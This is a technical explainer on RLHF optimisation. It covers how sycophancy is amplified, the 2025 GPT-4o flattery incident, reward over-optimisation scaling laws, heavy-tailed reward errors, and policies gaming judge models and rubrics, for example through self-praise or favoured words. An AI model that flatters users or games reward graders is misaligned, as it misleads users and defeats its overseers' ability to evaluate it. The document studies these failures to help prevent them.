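$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)$$

Under the best policy, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$, where the denominator is $Z(x)$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under $\pi_0$, divided by $Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is positive, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's replies.

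Suppose 30% of the base policy's replies agree with a user's false belief, and agreement scores one point more than correction. At $\beta = 1$, each agreeing reply gets a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and each correction a weight of 1. The new share of agreement is $0.3 \times 2.72 / (0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7)$, or 54%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a base policy that agrees 1% of the time.

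| Optimisation strength β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 90% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy that is confident of the facts shows almost no amplification because it produces so few agreeing replies. Judging by the table, this protection seems to work only at moderate optimisation strengths.

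The average scores of the two groups don't always predict the direction of change. Suppose that corrections all score 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score −1 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score +3. Agreeing replies then score 0.6 points lower on average. If they start as 30% of all replies, their share falls to 28% at $\beta = 0.2$ but rises to 50% at $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99% at $\beta = 3$. A lab that started with a short, gentle training run would see sycophancy fall and might conclude that continuing was safe.

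### How rater bias gets into the reward

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a one-point advantage for agreement means that raters prefer the agreeing reply 73% of the time. More generally, Shapira and colleagues take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, convert the raters' preference into log-odds, and average over the pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \text{ agrees},\; y_0 \text{ corrects}}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

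When the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreement gets a higher average score exactly when $B$ is positive, and $B$ can be negative even if agreement wins most comparisons. For example, raters might prefer agreement to an ordinary correction 60% of the time, but one correction in ten might be so good that they prefer it to agreement 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, yet $B$ is slightly negative (−0.09) because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. If the model fits badly, $B$ must exceed a bound on the fitting error to guarantee that agreement scores higher.

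Raters may favour replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Because of the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model will be more sycophantic if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, thumbs-up buttons are a riskier source of reward than paid annotators.

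Their remedy subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting replies under the base policy, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the simple example, the penalty is exactly one point at every $\beta$, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with charming replies, the penalty is zero at $\beta = 0.2$, 0.85 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.2 at $\beta = 3$. The penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those that agree no more often than the base policy, so it preserves as much as possible of what was learned from the reward model.

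To use the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, a lab would need to know which user beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement. The policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the minimal one but did not test it, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

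Their experiments measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions on which the user was mistaken and, for each one, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the replies with public reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Next, they sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$ sampling). With more samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimisation would therefore make the model more truthful on most of these questions, and an average over all of them could hide the increase in sycophancy on the rest.

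### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

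The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

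The covariance rule would predict this. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections half a point higher, user ratings score agreement one point higher, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. Agreement then earns more total reward once user ratings have more than a third of the weight. Optimising harder makes the model more honest below that threshold and more sycophantic above it, so a modest change in the weights can reverse the direction of training.

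OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to favour the same agreeableness that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

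The account is good evidence that a major lab's reward signals can combine badly. It is weaker evidence about user ratings in particular, because several things changed at once and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

### How far can a lab push?

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human grader with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

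They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, best-of-$n$ sampling does best at $d = 2.5$, and by $d = 5$ it has lost everything it gained. The first formula, fitted to samples of up to 1,000 replies, correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data postponed the decline. A larger policy started out better and had less to gain, but did not over-optimise any more than a smaller one.

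Later studies have found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons, but later work has added one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

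$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible replies and $p$ is the share of those replies that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. A lab should therefore let $K$ grow roughly like $\log(pM)$. If $K$ is smaller, the lab wastes some of its data. If it is larger, the policy moves further than the data can guide it.

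In their tests, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Growth this slow means that extra data helps very little. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several settings, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

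A lab can't take a safe KL budget directly from this formula, because the tests selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. The labels in both studies also came from a model, so neither study could measure the additional over-optimisation that any difference between what annotators choose and what people really want would cause.

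### What a KL penalty can't prevent

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is reliable. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy moved away from the base model more slowly, but its true quality at a given distance was no better. The penalty also does not remove a systematic bias. The 54% and 90% in the false-belief example come from optimal policies with the penalty already included.

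*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a worse possibility. It models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and examines how often the error is very large. The probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose a policy usually copies the base policy, but with probability $10/t$ it writes a reply with an error of at least $t$, enough to add 10 points to its average reward. The table compares the policy's KL divergence from the base policy when the base policy produces such errors with probability $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail) and with probability $e^{-t}$ (a light tail).

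| Size of error, $t$ | How often the policy uses it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the 10 points with almost no KL divergence from the base policy by using larger errors less often. Tightening the KL limit doesn't help, since any limit above zero allows some policy with an enormous proxy reward whose true quality need be no better than the base policy's. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 10 whether the policy uses larger errors less often or smaller ones more often. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty is weakened.

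Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. This failure therefore seems unlikely with such models, and a lab can rule it out by capping the reward. Even with heavy tails, only some high-scoring policies are disastrous, and training might not find them. But the reassuring theorem requires errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt this holds in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates length or agreement makes errors that depend on what the reply contains.

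### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In the work discussed so far, a more accurate reward model has been safer to optimise, though not completely safe. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it can also be less effective for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the learning algorithm also needs the scores to differ enough to indicate which replies to make more likely.

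Suppose a policy writes an excellent reply (true value 1) 10% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 45% of the time and a bad one (0) 45% of the time.

| Reward model | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 |

At the start of training, training on the second model raises the probability of the excellent reply about 60 times as fast as training on the first, and raises average true value more than five times as fast. Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix the problem in this example. But two reward models with the same overall scale can still differ in this way if one uses most of its range to separate sensible replies from gibberish that the policy never writes.

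Reward variance, the variance of the scores over the replies that the current policy writes, limits how fast training can raise the expected reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. Different policies write different replies, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another, and no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

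In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using another reward model as the source of truth. Some of their measurements are below.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own replies | Accuracy on replies from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
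| Perfect ranking with scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked replies perfectly but gave them similar scores raised true reward more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Accuracy on the existing dataset was a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training, and models that were accurate there but inaccurate on the policy's own replies tended to cause reward hacking.

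This result is about speed and doesn't mean that labs should want inaccurate reward models. With longer training, true reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise with that score. A lab that stops training early, as labs often do to avoid over-optimisation, has the most to gain from high variance.

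### Gaming judge models and rubrics

Many labs now replace the reward model with a judge model and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This score lies between 0 and 1, so the heavy-tailed failure can't occur, but a policy can still game it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial patterns in an answer could earn false credit even when the judge had a reference answer.

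Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

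The weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, so average accuracy was again a poor guide to how reliable a grader is when a model is optimised against it. Both judges mistakenly gave credit to replies that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic.

A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. After a model was trained with the strong judge in medicine, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78% when comparing them without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a reply for including something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric for the antibiotics question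 can easily require the fact that colds are viral, but it can't list every false claim that a longer answer might add.

This explanation fits the data, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the weights. Their panel also consists of models, which may have their own biases.

To avoid the problem of unknown biases, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever a reply had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. A model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without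 the bonus.

The policy took much longer to exploit some biases than others. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 but didn't exploit self-praise until about step 478. Early in training, replies with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, while replies with self-praise were less likely to be. This fits the covariance rule, which depends on a behaviour's correlation with the total reward, including the part that is correct. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two experiments where no hacking appeared, the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

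A lab can also overfit while improving the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54. When an automated system then optimised another model's instructions against a judge, it filled every explanation with vocabulary the judge rewarded.

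*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks gaming by regularly grading the policy with a second, stronger judge. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the policy is learning to please the first judge, whereas a constant gap could just mean that one judge is more generous. The method also randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They measured how much the policy's ordinary answers differed from those it wrote with the rubric in view. Under the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time that quality stopped improving, while the training reward was still rising.

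### What new labels can fix

If the reward model fails on text unlike its training data, researchers can collect comparisons of the new policy's replies and train it again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add about three times as much as going from four to five.

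Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated annotators. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores, which measured true quality, narrowed with each round, and most of the improvement came in the first three. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy moved very far from the base model. After four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance, though some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried.

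The two choices that mattered most were which comparisons to train the reward model on and which policy to start each round from. Training on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, presumably because old data still helps to rule out old mistakes. Reusing old comparisons is safe with a simulated annotator whose preferences never change, but with real people whose preferences drift, the old labels may be wrong. Starting each round from the base policy was also more reliable than continuing from the last policy. A policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover even with a better reward model, partly because its replies had become less varied.

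Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes in copying the annotators, but not a bias that the annotators share. The simulated annotators in these experiments had no such bias, because their scores defined true quality. If real raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a false belief, the reward model will learn the same preference from their new comparisons.

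## Can the agent still learn by trying everything?

New labels can correct a reward model only on the kinds of reply that somebody has graded, so the lab has to decide which replies the policy should try. In reinforcement learning, this problem is called exploration.

### Random trials and optimism

The simplest method is to act at random some of the time. The agent in the factory might pick the action with the highest estimated value on 90% of days and a random action on the rest. That is enough to discover that servicing a worn machine is worthwhile. Random trials work badly when a reward requires many correct choices in a row, as with the combination lock that never clicks.

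Optimism is usually more efficient. The agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is as good as possible, then lowers its estimate with experience. In the factory, no policy can be worth more than 16, because the largest daily reward is 8 and the discount factor is ½. Suppose every estimate starts at 16 and each new experience replaces the old estimate. After one day of running the worn machine, the estimate for running it falls to $2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 16 = 10$. Servicing still has an estimate of 16, so the agent tries that next. An agent whose estimates started at zero might never have tried servicing.

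*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for acting on optimistic estimates of reward. If an estimate is right, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the agent gets information that improves its later choices.

The theory also bounds how long this takes. With one state, $A$ actions and $T$ tries, good algorithms have a worst-case regret of roughly $\sqrt{AT}$, or $\sqrt{A/T}$ per try. With ten actions, an agent needs about 1,000 tries to bring the regret per try down to 0.1. The bounds also grow with the number of states.

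A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ tries can't exceed $T$, so the $\sqrt{AT}$ bound is informative only when $T$ is larger than $A$, the number of possible responses. Here, that takes about $10^{470}$ tries. Treating each token as an action doesn't help, because every possible beginning of a response is then a separate state.

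To get a useful bound, theorists have to assume that one response carries information about others, as Chatterji and colleagues did with their short list of features.

### Optimism when the grader is unreliable

Optimism sends the policy towards unfamiliar replies, where a reward model makes its largest errors. The argument for optimism also depends on the agent correcting an overestimate by trying the action, and a frozen reward model never provides that correction. If it overrates an unfamiliar reply by 3 points, it will do so every time the policy tries that reply.

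Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare optimism with pessimism, which lowers the score of uncertain replies. They treat the reward for a reply as a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging the usual weight $e^{\beta r}$ over a normal distribution and converting it back into a reward gives the optimistic score. The pessimistic score comes from imagining an adversary who can make the reward worse but pays a price for moving away from the estimated distribution. The two scores are

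$$r_{\text{optimistic}} = \mu + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{pessimistic}} = \mu - \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

Suppose a familiar reply has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the scores are as follows.

| Reply | Optimistic score | Mean | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
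| Unfamiliar | 1.30 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

An optimistic learner chooses the unfamiliar reply, while a pessimistic one avoids it. If the reply's true value is 1.5, the pessimistic learner may never correct its estimate, because it collects no data that would reduce the variance. If the true value is −1, the optimistic learner will keep writing the reply until somebody labels it correctly.

Both approaches need a reliable measure of uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. A lab can train several reward models and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty, but Hahami and colleagues note that such models can share faults. If all of them overrate invented references, the variance between their scores will be small, and pessimism won't correct the error.

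Fresh human labels justify optimism again only if people can recognise a bad reply of an unfamiliar kind. An annotator who has read hundreds of ordinary answers about colds may have no practice judging a novel argument about immunology. If the argument is false but convinces the annotator, the new label confirms the learner's optimistic estimate of the reply. More labels of the same kind would then make the learner more confident in that wrong estimate.

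A lab can handle uncertainty differently for annotators and users. It can send uncertain replies to careful annotators and show users only replies that score well on a pessimistic estimate. This keeps most of the risk away from users but takes a lot of the annotators' time.

### What it costs to ask people

Human judgements are much scarcer than model outputs. A person who made one comparison a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than eight years to make a million.

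Live users supply feedback faster, but experimental replies can harm them. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and tries unusual replies in 1% of them, it experiments in 10,000 conversations a day, some with people who are ill or facing a deadline. When performance is measured by regret, a bad reply is lost reward that later improvements can outweigh. That is reasonable in a game, where the same player loses now and wins later, but a person who followed a chatbot's bad advice may get nothing from the improvement. The requirement to try every action in every state infinitely often also assumes that the agent can always get back to try again, but some harm is irreversible.

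### What the base policy covers

Language models have one advantage over an agent that starts with random actions, because the base policy already gives most of its probability to grammatical and relevant text. The useful question is therefore how often it writes a good answer.

Theorists measure this with coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as

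$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the KL penalty. A large coefficient means poor coverage, because the best policy relies on some response that the base policy rarely writes.

Suppose one response is right and the base policy produces it with a probability of one in a million per sample. Finding it then takes a million samples on average. A million samples give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million give a 95% chance.

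The KL penalty affects whether this search is worthwhile. If the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, the earlier formula for the best policy gives these figures.

| Optimisation strength β | Share of right answers under the best policy | Coverage coefficient | Gain in the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 148 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 2% | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 77% | 770,000 | 0.10 |
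| 20 | 99.8% | 998,000 | 0.31 |

At $\beta = 5$, even the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective would almost never give the right answer, so a learner that fails to find that answer scores almost as well on that objective. Guarantees for a strong KL penalty can therefore look reassuring but still allow the learner to miss the answer people want.

The main result in Foster and colleagues separates the number of grades a learner needs from the number of samples it has to draw. They assume that differences in reward depend linearly on $d$ features of the responses, and that the learner sees a response's features only after sampling it. A well-designed learner can then succeed with a modest number of grades even when coverage is poor. But if there are enough features and rewards differ by at most 1, the learner has to draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of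 $C$ and $e^{\beta/2}$, unless it gets grades for a large fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem with one hidden good response, which the learner can find either by searching through possible reward functions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, or by sampling until the response turns up.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses extra computation to reduce human effort. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base policy and requests grades only for pairs that differ in ways earlier graded pairs don't cover. It then fits a reward function, draws more responses, and accepts or rejects each one so that responses with high predicted rewards become more common. In this step it cautiously ignores predicted differences in directions the graded pairs didn't cover. Finally, it requests grades for some of the accepted responses and repeats the process.

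The number of grades grows roughly with $d^2$ and doesn't depend on $C$, while the number of samples grows with $C$. In the one-in-a-million example, a lab might therefore need very few human judgements but many millions of model outputs. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to run, because it filters samples from the base policy and can need about $C$ of them for each reply. Foster and colleagues prove that methods that explore only with ordinary trained policies can't match this guarantee in polynomial time.

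Exploring in smaller steps can help a great deal. Suppose the right answer depends on 20 choices, and the base policy makes each one correctly half the time. It then has about a one in a million chance of getting the whole answer right. With a further assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, and the coverage coefficient in this example is then about 2.

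### Choosing which replies to compare

Most online RLHF is much simpler than SpannerSampling. In online DPO, the current policy writes two replies, a grader picks one, and the lab updates the policy on all the comparisons so far. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because the policy tries something new only by chance.

Passive exploration can provably fail even with just two possible replies. For some base policies, online DPO has a constant chance of remaining at least ⅛ below the best objective for the first $\tfrac12 e^{\beta/8}$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 100$ (a KL weight of 0.01). This happens because the base policy writes the better reply so rarely that the two are never compared.

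Their alternative, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), changes two things. It compares a reply from the current policy with one from the base policy, and it adds this term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the base policy's reply in round $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Lowering this term makes the base policy's usual replies less likely and other replies more likely. The ordinary DPO loss counteracts this where the comparisons show that the usual replies are better.

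XPO's guarantee depends on whether any single distribution could cover all the policies the learner might choose, a property called coverability. This can hold even when the base policy has poor coverage. The number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially with $\beta$, but it grows like $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. This factor is about 55 when $R = 1$ and about 485 million when $R = 5$. The bound also assumes that the lab can find the policy that minimises the new loss, which may be hard.

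In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO scored 27.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard after three rounds, compared with 24.9 for the same method without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 or 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The labels came from a preference model, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the more exploratory replies.

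Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that earlier methods choose the wrong comparisons. Suppose one reply is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The VPO algorithm rewards uncertainty about how a reply compares with a fixed standard, but draws both replies from its current policy. If it hasn't tried the good reply, it can keep favouring the two worthless ones and comparing them with each other, which gives it no information about the good one. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least ½ in every round after the first, up to round $\tfrac12 e^{\beta R}$. At $\beta = 10$ and $R = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

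Comparing each new reply with one from the base policy, as XPO does, has a different weakness. Suppose the base policy nearly always writes a reply worth 0, and the learner must choose between replies worth 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one beats the base reply 99.995% of the time and the other 99.97%, so these comparisons barely help the learner tell them apart. Compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that a learner using this sampling rule can also perform worse than the best policy for very many rounds, though here their lower bound guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64.

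Their own rule compares a reply from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The standard of comparison improves as the policy does, so the results remain informative. They write $\beta$ for the weight on the KL penalty and prove that regret grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. In terms of the optimisation strength $\beta$, which is the inverse of that weight, the bound becomes

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; T^{(1+\beta)/(1+2\beta)} \times \text{polynomial factors}$$

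The exponent of $T$ is ⅔ at $\beta = 1$ and about 0.502 at $\beta = 100$, so the bound approaches the usual $\sqrt T$ growth as optimisation gets stronger. The bound also includes a factor for how badly the base policy's behaviour conflicts with human preferences, which matters less as $\beta$ grows. The bound has no exponential dependence on the reward range, which Xie and colleagues had considered unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model.

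However, the polynomial factors include the number of possible replies. The theorem treats every reply as a separate action and ignores the prompt, so its bound is as vacuous for text as $\sqrt{AT}$. XPO can handle an enormous set of replies, but its bound gets much worse as the range of rewards widens. Li and Yan's method can handle a wide range of rewards but not an enormous set of replies. Their diagnosis of uninformative comparisons is probably more useful to a lab than their rate. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also pairs replies from the current and previous policies.

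Other theorists doubt that an exploration bonus is needed. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the total regret of a learner that follows its current reward estimate never exceeds a fixed bound. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) gives a related guarantee. The KL penalty maintains exploration by keeping the policy from dropping any reply that the base policy writes. If estimated rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, a reply keeps at least $e^{-2\beta B}$ of its original probability.

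This is consistent with the lower bounds. At $\beta = 10$ and $B = 1$, a reply's probability could fall to as little as two billionths of its original value, and a bounded regret can still be far too large for any real training run. Following the current estimate is sensible when the KL penalty is strong and good replies are already fairly common.

### Does reinforcement learning find new abilities?

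If training can reward only what the policy tries, it might just make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the current dispute by reporting that base models could already sample the reasoning that trained models used, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

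Two results support that view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the school mathematics problems it had got right only after training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested one 14-billion-parameter model and found that training raised its first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, but that the base model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 attempts at each problem.

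Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined why training had raised a model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) likewise found that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

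These results show that the base model can carry out most of the steps, but choosing the right 4% of tokens may itself be an ability. Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model's distribution, making likely solutions more likely. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the competition problems, so training had done more than sharpen that distribution.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the drop in pass@k hides real discoveries. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. Most updates went to problems the model could already solve and made its answers to them less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average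 first-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems the model got wrong in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because every attempt is wrong, training lowers the probability of all of them and shifts it to answers the model hasn't tried, which is a crude form of exploration. A refined version raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

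Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Some of the apparent discoveries could therefore be rare successes that training made common. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence. It reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end.

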